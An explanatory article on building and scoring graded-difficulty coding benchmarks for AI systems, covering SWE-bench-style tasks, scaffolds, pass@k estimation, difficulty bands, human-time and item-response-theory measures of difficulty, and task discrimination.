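# Designing coding test suites of graded difficulty for AI systems

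## What a graded coding suite is and how it is scored

A graded coding suite is a fixed set of programming tasks that evaluators use to measure how well AI systems write software. The tasks range in difficulty from ones that nearly every current system solves to ones that no system has solved. AI companies publish scores on such suites when they release a model. Some also use them to judge risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a coding suite as one of the company's checks on how far a model could act on its own.

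Evaluators used to score generated code mainly by how closely its text resembled a known solution, which penalises correct programs written differently. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead ran the code on HumanEval, their suite of 164 short Python problems. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, moved from single functions to whole projects, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. In August 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a screened selection of 500 tasks. It was the usual benchmark until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests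 and to models having seen the solutions in training. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder suite from the company Scale AI, but in July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Tasks in newer suites require more work. DeepSWE has 113 newly written tasks. In ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, systems must rebuild 200 programs from scratch. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an early account of both suites, no model had fully reproduced any of the programs. In November, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a suite of 100 tasks by practising engineers.

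### The parts of a coding task

A coding task has instructions, an environment, a grader and usually a reference solution. The instructions describe what to change or build. The environment is normally a snapshot of a repository, which is a project's full source code, on a machine that can run it. The grader is most often a set of hidden tests, which are small programs that call the changed code and check what it does. The reference solution is known to pass those tests.

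One of the simplest SWE-bench tasks, django-11099, shows how these fit together. Django is a widely used framework for building websites. The instructions are a bug report by a user, Robert Grosse, titled *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Grosse pointed out that Django checks usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should admit only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepts a username with a line break at the end. He suggested `\A` and `\Z` as stricter markers for the start and end of the name.

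The system being tested receives this report and Django's code from before the fix, but has no access to the tests. The evaluator then applies the system's changes to the code and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after a correct fix, and catch changes that break something else. The system solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. Django's own tests for this feature, in Debian's copy of *test_validators.py*, require both username checks to reject a name that ends in a line break and still accept ordinary names.

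The reference solution changes two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z` in each check. It leaves the start of the pattern alone because `^` already rejects a line break there. A system that followed Grosse's suggestion exactly would write slightly different code that behaves the same way. That code should pass too, which is the advantage of running code instead of comparing its text with the reference solution.

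Most SWE-bench tasks are larger. Jimenez and colleagues report that the average task has 195 words of instructions, 438,000 lines of existing code and a reference solution that changes about 33 lines. They began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept a request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, it changed the project's tests, and at least one test went from failing to passing when they applied it. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing behaviour still works. These tests can catch a solution that looks right but isn't. On a task from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, one model edited the correct function but wrote it as if a certain setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off exposed the mistake.

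Collecting tasks automatically on this scale also brings in unfair ones. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task. They judged whether the instructions were clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of the sample. It then assembled a final set of 500 by keeping as many as it could of the remaining tasks that the developers expected to take over an hour, and choosing the rest at random.

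A grader can give partial credit. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, each task has a list of weighted criteria, and a run earns the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies. Failing an essential criterion caps the score, and breaking certain rules, such as the one against altering the project's own tests, reduces it to zero. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose partial credit because four of their seven models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs. Pass/fail grading would have placed those four within about three points of each other, whereas with partial credit they range from 32.2% to 40.0%. The drawback is that someone must choose the weights. Before using a grader, the team also required it to give the reference solution a score of exactly 1, and to give 0 to both the untouched repository and a change that only added a comment.

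### Why the thing scored is a system

A language model takes in text and produces text. To repair Django, it needs a scaffold, which is software that opens files, runs commands, returns the output to the model and decides when to stop. A suite scores the model and scaffold together as one system.

The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. In 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 SWE-bench tasks, depending on the scaffold. The effect has persisted. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the suite's 731 public tasks with both Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers the model only a command line, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool.

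| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The largest model leads the smallest by 13.1 points with Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 with Codex CLI. The two smaller models also swap ranks, though the margins are about a point and may be due to chance. A claim like "GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-5.4-nano at coding" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scaffold. Scaffolds affect scores partly because models can fail to operate the tools they supply. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that this happened often with some models, and the run then failed whether or not the model could have fixed the bug.

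The budget is also part of the system. CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task on a machine with 8 processors and 16 GB of memory, while Vrdoljak and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps. Evaluators also have to decide how to treat runs that exceed the budget. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that hit a limit, which affected 55 runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 of Claude Opus 5.5, but only two of any other model. Counting those runs as failures could produce different scores from the same behaviour.

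### Runs, pass rates and the results table

A run is one attempt by one system at one task. A model's output is partly random, so two runs of the same system on the same task can end differently. Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that a single run of Codex would pass each of three HumanEval problems. It was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple letter-shuffling code.

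A system's pass rate on a task is the share of runs in which it solves the task. Evaluators keep these rates in a results table, with a row for each system and a column for each task. A cell holds a 1 or a 0 if there was one run, and an average if there were several. The table for ExpertCrowd-SWE has 7 rows and 100 columns. One cell is empty because a model had no valid run there, and each of the other 699 averages five runs, for 3,495 runs in all. The average of a row is the system's pass rate on the suite, which is its score, and the average of a column is a first measure of how hard the task was for these systems. The column averages in this table range from 2.5% to 69.5%.

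A results table supports more than one kind of score. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run solves a task, averaged over the suite. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs solves it. Codex, for example, scored 28.8% with one attempt per task and 70.2% with 100.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k runs and see whether any succeeds, but the answer then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues make a larger number of runs, n, count the successes, c, and compute for each task

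pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. Suppose a system solves a task in 3 of 10 runs. Its pass@1 is 3/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the runs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them use only the seven failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

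Estimating pass@5 from the observed rate of 0.3 as 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, is biased because the results of this method average too low over many repetitions of the experiment. For example, suppose a system has a one-half chance of solving a task, so its true pass@2 is 0.75, and it is run twice. Both runs fail a quarter of the time, and the method gives 0. One run succeeds half the time, and it gives 0.75. Both succeed a quarter of the time, and it gives 1. The average is 0.625. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same three cases, which average to exactly 0.75. At k = 1, their formula gives the share of successful runs. Researchers still use it, for example in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training models to write code in several languages.

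Whether pass@1 or pass@k is the better score depends on whether a user could recognise the successful attempt among several. When Chen and colleagues took 100 attempts per problem from an improved Codex and used the hidden tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the attempt whose words the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Brand and Denain prefer pass@1 because it is closer to what people experience when they use a coding tool. The choice of score can also change which system looks stronger. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

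### Three bands of tasks

The tasks fall into three bands based on the results table. Nearly all the compared systems solve the tasks in the easy band, only some solve those in the middle band, and none solve those in the unsolved band.

Easy tasks mainly check that the set-up works. If a strong system fails a two-line repair that all its rivals manage, a likely explanation is a fault in its scaffold or environment, which the evaluator should check before publishing a score. Middle tasks separate the systems, since a task adds to the gap between two scores only when the systems perform differently on it. Tasks that no system can solve yet add nothing to current scores, but they leave room to measure stronger systems and delay saturation, when all the leading systems score near the top.

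A band describes how hard tasks are for particular systems at a particular date. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved 33.2% in August 2024 with the best scaffold that OpenAI tried, and by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. The newer system therefore solved at least 238 tasks that GPT-4o had failed, although the tasks had not changed. The band also depends on which systems are tested. On one ExpertCrowd-SWE task, about a user cancelling a job that is already running, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero in every run. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model overall, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with less than half its overall score, averaged 75.6% on this task. An evaluator who tested only Claude and Grok would put the task in the unsolved band, and adding DeepSeek would move it to the middle.

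In a toy example, an evaluator has sorted a suite of 100 tasks into difficulty bands using the results of a dozen systems. Two of those systems, A and B, each ran once on every task.

| Band | Tasks | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 30 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Unsolved | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Whole suite | 100 | 51 | 9 | 3 | 37 |

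System A solves 40 + 11 + 9 = 60 tasks and system B solves 40 + 11 + 3 = 54. The six-point gap comes entirely from 12 tasks in the middle band, nine that only A solves and three that only B solves. A and B get the same result on each of the other 88 tasks. Eighteen of those 88 are still in the middle band because some of the other ten systems got different results on them. If the evaluator had sorted the tasks by A and B alone, the easy band would have 51 tasks, the middle band 12 and the unsolved band 37.

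## What makes a task hard, and how difficulty is measured

The easy, middle and unsolved bands sort tasks only roughly, and only after several systems have attempted them. For a finer measure of difficulty, evaluators can time skilled people on a task, ask an expert to label it, measure the share of systems that fail it, or estimate its difficulty jointly with the ability of the systems that tried it. These measures often disagree, partly because a task can be hard for several reasons, and people and AI systems struggle with different things.

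### Sources of difficulty

A task can be hard because it takes a lot of work, or because each step depends on the result of the one before. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately on terminal tasks, in which a system types commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. They define work as the number of operations a task requires, and estimate it from the length of the reference solution. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the system has to read one turn's output before it can choose the next commands. Writing a hundred unrelated configuration files takes a lot of work but has almost no depth, since a system can write them all in one turn. Repairing an old server may have great depth, because each fix can expose an error that nobody could have foreseen.

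To estimate depth, Huang and colleagues limited two models to a fixed number of turns and recorded the smallest limit under which either succeeded. They sampled 734 tasks from six collections. Of the AI-generated tasks that their main model could solve, 94% took no more than three turns. In the two collections that people had written or reviewed, other models passed the deeper tasks less often, even after an adjustment for work. The rank correlation was a modest −0.31, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that deeper tasks always had lower pass rates, so depth explains only part of the difficulty. Only tasks high in both work and depth were clearly harder than the rest. Adding independent steps to a task may therefore make it longer without making it harder.

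The wording of the instructions also affects how hard a task is. *TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 18 versions of the instructions for each of 364 short Python tasks, six at each of three levels of detail. Five models, the strongest of them GPT-3.5, then wrote five programs for every version. One task was to write a database query that finds people within an age range. All five models solved it with the original instructions, but its estimated difficulty across the 18 versions was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original instructions included an example of the finished query, and the new versions left it out.

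The opposite happened with a task that checks whether a list of numbers is in order. All five models failed it with the original instructions, which excluded lists with "more than 1 duplicate of the same number", but its difficulty across the 18 versions was only 0.17. The models did better, for example, when told to reject a list if any number "appears more than twice". All five models are now old, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording. But a suite normally has only one set of instructions per task, so its results cannot show whether a failure came from the programming or from an ambiguous phrase.

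Designers generally want only some of these sources of difficulty. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) advises that difficulty should come from the problem itself, not from trick formatting, wordy instructions or scarce computing resources.

### Human working time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. Its suite has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and work as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour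 and four hours give two hours. For tasks without a successful timed attempt, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

The time a person needs to complete a task is an easily understood measure of difficulty, and it stays the same when stronger AI systems appear. But it is expensive to measure, since one attempt at a 20-hour task takes half of a professional's working week. It also depends on what the person already knows. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long experts would take in their usual jobs, because the people it hires are new to each task. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

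The times are also noisy. In a note from March 2026, METR estimated the noise by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with the times later recorded. About 80% of single timed attempts fell within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of about 4. For a task that truly takes two hours, most single attempts would therefore take between 40 minutes and six hours, and most estimates would lie between 30 minutes and eight hours. Timing more people reduces the noise. If their errors are independent, the geometric mean of four attempts should fall within a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3) of the true length 80% of the time. Any estimate of a system's ability that is based on these times will also be affected by their noise.

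Even an exact measure of how long a task takes people would not determine how hard it is for an AI system. METR looked at OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If difficulty depended only on human time, it would be expected to solve each task in roughly half of its runs, because METR estimates that it has an even chance of success on tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes.

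GPT-5's results were unanimous on about two-thirds of the tasks, meaning that it succeeded in every run or failed in every run. METR aims for six runs per task, so a system with an even chance on every task would have unanimous results on only about 3% of them (one in 64 with six successes and one in 64 with six failures). Some of the difference may come from noise in the listed times, since a task listed at two hours might really take 40 minutes. The rest suggests that tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for GPT-5. METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty for models.

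The mismatch may arise because people and AI systems find different things easy. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* points out that a language model can read and cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI systems on everyday computer use instead of programming. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the AI systems, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that take less than 30 minutes. The paper's explanation is that even short tasks involve perceiving and interacting with a screen, which the systems found hard. Human time was therefore a better guide to machine difficulty for long tasks than for short ones.

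### Expert labels and contest ratings

Asking an expert to rate a task's difficulty takes minutes instead of hours. For example, OpenAI's reviewers sorted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified into four groups by how long they expected each to take, from under 15 minutes to over four hours.

How well a difficulty label predicts pass rates depends on who assigns it. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of terminal tasks, each task's author rated it as easy, medium or hard. Huang and colleagues found that these ratings had a correlation of −0.46 with the pass rates of AI systems, so tasks with harder labels tended to have lower pass rates. When a language model had set the labels while generating the tasks, the correlation was only −0.07 to −0.11. Labels of this kind record the difficulty that the designers requested, and the generated tasks may not match it.

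Human judgement of difficulty can also be far off. Tambon and colleagues paid developers to estimate how long 120 of their tasks would take, and compared the answers with the tasks' difficulty for the five models. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.21 for one set of tasks and 0.14 for the other. One task was to replace the spaces in a text with underscores, but any run of more than two spaces with a single dash. The developers typically expected it to take five minutes. Its difficulty for the models was 0.96 out of 1, because they kept mixing up the two rules. Current systems are unlikely to make that mistake, so a comparison between human and machine difficulty can go out of date quickly.

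Programming contest ratings are free for evaluators to use and are based on many people's real attempts. But they describe how hard a problem was for human contestants, and Tambon and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to language models.

### The share of systems that fail

An evaluator who already has a results table can calculate each task's failure rate without running more tests. This rate measures difficulty for AI systems directly, without using people as a proxy. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* describes testing on models as the best available diagnostic of difficulty, though not its definition, and notes that testing often shows a supposedly hard task to be easy, or the reverse.

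A task's failure rate, like its difficulty band, depends on which systems attempted it. Suppose an evaluator adds a task to a suite in 2026 and runs only the newest systems on it, while an older task has results mainly from weaker systems. If both tasks have a 50% failure rate, the new one is probably much harder.

### Difficulty estimated jointly with ability

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the systems together. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, each system has one number for its ability and each task has one number for its difficulty. The chance that a system solves a task is

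P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where exp is the exponential function. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. Only the difference matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. To fit the model, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results table most probable.

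Suppose that results on many other tasks have already fixed the abilities of six systems at −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The four weakest attempt task X and the four strongest attempt task Y.

| Task | Abilities of the systems that attempted it | Solved by | Failure rate | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 2 of 4 | 50% | −0.5 |
| Y | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 1.5 |

The best-fitting difficulty is the value at which the formula predicts as many solutions as there were. For X that value is −0.5, which gives the four systems chances of 18%, 38%, 62% and 82% of solving it. These add up to two expected solutions, matching the actual count. The systems that attempted Y are two units stronger on average, so the same calculation gives a difficulty two units higher. The tasks have the same failure rate, but a system with an ability of 1 has an 82% chance of solving X and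 a 38% chance of solving Y.

This works only if other results connect the systems. If two groups of systems attempted completely separate sets of tasks, a higher pass rate in one group could mean either stronger systems or easier tasks.

The method needs results from many systems, but some results can be missing. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) had results for 51% of its system-task pairs. When half of those results were deleted, the new difficulty estimates still correlated with the originals at above 0.97. Its model also estimates each task's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of solving it rises with ability.

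Joint estimates have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues related theirs to human time. On METR's tasks, each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, and this relationship accounted for 81% of the variation. This result is compatible with METR's finding about GPT-5. METR's tasks range from seconds to most of a day, and over such a wide range even a rough measure puts most tasks in the right order. Between 90 minutes and three hours, however, predicted difficulty rises by less than one unit, so other differences between tasks can easily outweigh the increase.

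Liu and colleagues then used the relationship in reverse, to estimate human times from the results of AI systems. They tested it on Cybench, a suite of security competition challenges with recorded times for the first human solution. Of their estimates, 92.3% were between half and twice the recorded time. Estimates based on plain failure rates were much too short, which they attribute to failure rates ignoring differences in ability. They also asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate the times from the task descriptions. The models ranked the challenges roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times.

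The one-parameter model assumes that a stronger system has a better chance on every task, yet DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 on one ExpertCrowd-SWE task. The model also cannot estimate the difficulty of a task that no system has solved, because a higher difficulty always makes the observed failures more probable, so the best-fitting value is infinite. Liu and colleagues excluded unsolved Cybench tasks for this reason. A few successes may not be enough for a good estimate either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which applies a similar method to whole benchmarks, concludes that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them.

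### Predicting difficulty without running any system

Joint estimates require runs, which cost money. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, put the cost of testing one system on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. They tried to predict which systems would solve a task using only the task's contents. They used public results from four suites: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. In GSO, a system must make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's improved version.

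Ge and colleagues set some tasks aside and fitted the one-parameter model to the results on the others. They then described every task in numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 read the issue text, the tests and the reference solution, and rated features such as how much specialist knowledge the task needed and how complex the solution was. GPT-5.4 explored the repository and rated features such as its size and how widely the fix was likely to spread. Another language model turned the issue text and the solution into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents their content. Finally, the team fitted a linear formula to predict difficulty from all these numbers, and applied it to the tasks they had set aside.

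The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that the method gave a randomly chosen successful run a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Suite | Using only each system's average pass rate | Using the task's contents as well | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
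| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The ceiling is the accuracy of a one-parameter model fitted to all the results, including those to be predicted. Predictions based on the tasks' contents closed 54% of the gap to the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, but only 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The issue text provided much of the predictive power. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the issue text alone reached an AUC of 0.786, which rose to 0.845 when the repository, tests and solution were included. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, including the additional material raised the AUC by only 0.01. The reference solution made the most difference on GSO, raising the AUC from 0.728 to 0.774. These results show which materials help predict difficulty, but Ge and colleagues note that this evidence cannot establish what causes it.

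Predictions were much weaker for a suite with no results. When Ge and colleagues trained on the other three suites, their best method reached 0.696 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with ceilings of about 0.91. They recommend treating such predictions as a coarse first estimate. A designer could use them to decide which draft tasks to test first, but not to settle a task's place in a graded suite.

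Ge and colleagues also split the ability of each system into one number for the model and one for the scaffold, which they add together:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)))

Different suites rarely have results for the same system, but their systems often share models or scaffolds. The split therefore connects the four results tables and puts all their tasks on one scale. It also makes it possible to predict results for new combinations of familiar models and scaffolds, with an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, both within 0.02 of the ceiling. These predictions can save some testing. For 30 held-out systems, the ability predicted before any runs was off by 0.79 units on average. Without such a prediction, it took about 10 randomly chosen tasks to estimate ability as accurately.

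Adding a scaffold's ability to a model's may not work for newer systems. In the CAIS comparison, switching to Codex CLI helped GPT-5.4-nano far more than GPT-5.4. If a scaffold contributed the same amount of ability to every model, the two should have gained about equally, since both score fairly close to 50%. Ge and colleagues warn that separating model ability from scaffold ability may stop working as companies train models together with particular scaffolds. They also caution that 46 of their 72 scaffolds appeared only once in the data, which is too little for a reliable estimate.

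On the common scale, the average difficulty is −0.867 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.407 for SWE-Bench Pro and 2.907 for GSO. Ge and colleagues give no average for Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks vary widely. By the formula, a system with a 50% chance of solving a SWE-Bench Pro task of average difficulty would have a 78% chance of solving an average SWE-bench Verified task and an 8% chance of solving an average GSO task.

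These averages leave out every task that no system had solved, so they understate how hard the suites are, especially for suites with more unsolved tasks. A suite could appear to become easier if a fault made some of its hardest solved tasks impossible, because those tasks would drop out of the average.

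## How much one task tells you about which system is stronger

The one-parameter model describes each task only by its difficulty, so it assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every task. But among real tasks of the same difficulty, a slightly stronger system may do much better on some, while strong and weak systems may have nearly equal chances on others. This steepness, called discrimination, and the task's difficulty together determine how much you can learn from a result about which system is stronger.

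### Discrimination and difficulty

The two-parameter model gives each task a second number, a, for its discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) credits the model to Lord (1952) and Birnbaum (1968). When a = 1, it is the same as the one-parameter model. A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, whatever a is. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 62% when a = 0.5, 73% when a = 1 and 88% when a = 2.

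A task's discrimination and difficulty affect a comparison differently. Suppose system A is one unit stronger than system B, and each attempts the same task once.

| Difficulty of the task | a | A's chance | B's chance | Only A solves it | Only B solves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between A and B | 1 | 62% | 38% | 38.7% | 14.3% |
| Three units easier | 1 | 97% | 92% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Midway between A and B | 2 | 73% | 27% | 53.4% | 7.2% |

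A task is discordant if exactly one of the two systems solves it. The chance of this is 53% for the first task but only 10% for the easier one. When a task is discordant, the odds that A solved it are about 2.7 to 1 for both tasks. Doubling the discrimination, a, raises those odds to 7.4 to 1. In general, the odds equal exp(a × the difference in ability), so they don't depend on the task's difficulty. Difficulty and discrimination therefore both affect how often a task separates two systems, but only discrimination affects how likely the system that solves it is to be the stronger one.

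Harder tasks are not necessarily better at distinguishing stronger systems from weaker ones, a property called discrimination. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics were relatively difficult but had the lowest average discrimination. High school psychology had one of the highest averages.

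### Information

Information measures how much one result narrows the estimate of a system's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance that this particular system solves the task. The information from independent tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

| Chance of solving the task | Information when a = 1 | Tasks needed to match one at 50% |
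|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25.3 |

One task that the system solves 50% of the time thus provides about as much information as five that it solves 95% of the time, or 25 that it solves 99% of the time. The formula is symmetrical, so a task solved 1% of the time provides as little information as one solved 99% of the time.

Information peaks at a 50% success rate because a small change in ability has its largest effect there. Suppose a system's ability rises by 0.1 and a = 1. Its chance of success rises by about 2.5 percentage points on a task it used to solve half the time, but by only about 0.1 points on a task it used to solve 99% of the time. Results on the second task are also less random, which makes a change easier to notice, but not by enough to make up for the smaller effect. The standard deviation of a single result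 is 0.5 at 50% and about 0.1 at 99%. The second task's effect is therefore about 25 times smaller and its standard deviation about five times smaller, so the ratio of effect to standard deviation is about five times smaller. Information is proportional to the square of that ratio, so the second task gives about 25 times less.

If a system is expected to pass a task 99% of the time, a failure would lower the estimate of its ability a lot. But only one run in a hundred fails, and the passes in the other 99 barely change the estimate.

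P is a single system's chance of solving the task, which can differ from the average of the task's column in the results table. If half the systems always solve a task and the other half never do, the column average is 50%, but no system has a 50% chance of solving it. The task shows which half a system belongs to, but cannot rank the systems within either half.

Evaluators can use the formula to choose tasks during a test. Ge and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified, each time giving the system the task that was most informative at its current estimated ability. Combined with their predictions of ability, this method beat random selection most clearly over the first few tasks. After about 40 tasks, the two were about equally accurate.

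### Correlation with the rest of the suite

A simpler way to check a task is to correlate systems' scores on it with their total scores on all the other tasks, which gives its item-rest correlation. An item-total correlation includes the task in the total, which inflates the result in a small suite. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives item-rest correlations for 567 MMLU questions and 66 language models. One question had a correlation of 0.84, so models that did well on the rest of the test usually answered it correctly. Others had correlations near or below zero.

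This correlation also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose that ten systems have evenly spaced scores on the rest of a suite. Only the best five solve task X, and only the best one solves task Y. Both tasks separate stronger systems from weaker ones without exception, yet the correlation is 0.87 for X and 0.52 for Y. An evaluator who discards tasks with low correlations could therefore lose the tasks that only the best systems solve.

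In the two-parameter model, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite for both tasks, because a steeper curve always fits a perfect split better. This estimate is also unreliable, because a perfect split can occur by chance. If only one of ten systems solves a task, and does so by pure luck, there is a one-in-ten chance that it is the strongest. Fitting software often avoids infinite values by assuming in advance that very large ones are unlikely.

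### Tasks that do not fit the pattern

If weaker systems solve a task more often than stronger ones, its discrimination is negative. With a = −1, a system one unit above the task's difficulty has a 27% chance of solving it, and a system one unit below has a 73% chance. The information formula squares a, so this task has the same information value as one with a = 1. Failing it is evidence of strength, but an ordinary suite score counts each success in a system's favour, so the task tends to raise weaker systems' scores more than stronger ones'.

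It makes sense to inspect a task that discriminates poorly between stronger and weaker systems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* lists possible reasons for poor discrimination, including ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key and a skill that the rest of the test hardly covers. In a coding suite, a hidden test might demand the exact wording of an old error message, so a system that improved the message would fail while one that left it unchanged would pass.

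DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 on one ExpertCrowd-SWE task by a margin that luck is unlikely to explain. This reversal isn't enough to show that the task has negative discrimination, because discrimination describes the trend across all the systems and this is only one pair.

Luck and faulty tests cause a different problem. If the tests accept some wrong solutions, even very weak systems will sometimes pass. If they reject some correct solutions, even very strong systems will sometimes fail. The four-parameter model represents this with a floor and a ceiling:

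P = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

For a task with a = 1 and a system whose ability equals the task's difficulty, the information is 0.25 if the tests are perfect. If the tests accept a quarter of wrong solutions, the floor is 25% and the information drops to 0.15. If they also reject a quarter of correct solutions, the ceiling is 75% and the information drops to 0.0625. The system then passes half the time, as it would with perfect tests, but the task gives only a quarter as much information, so a 50% pass rate doesn't guarantee that a task is informative.

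A task can also have low discrimination because it measures a different skill from the rest of the suite. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from a set of simple deduction puzzles about which animals fear which. The puzzles should all have tested the same ability, but when researchers grouped them by which models solved them, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The results seemed to depend partly on which animals each model tended to name. A coding task that measures a different skill may still be sound. If most of a suite is bug repairs, a well-made task about speeding up a program could have low discrimination because the systems that are best at repairs are not the best at optimisation.

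### What the model assumes

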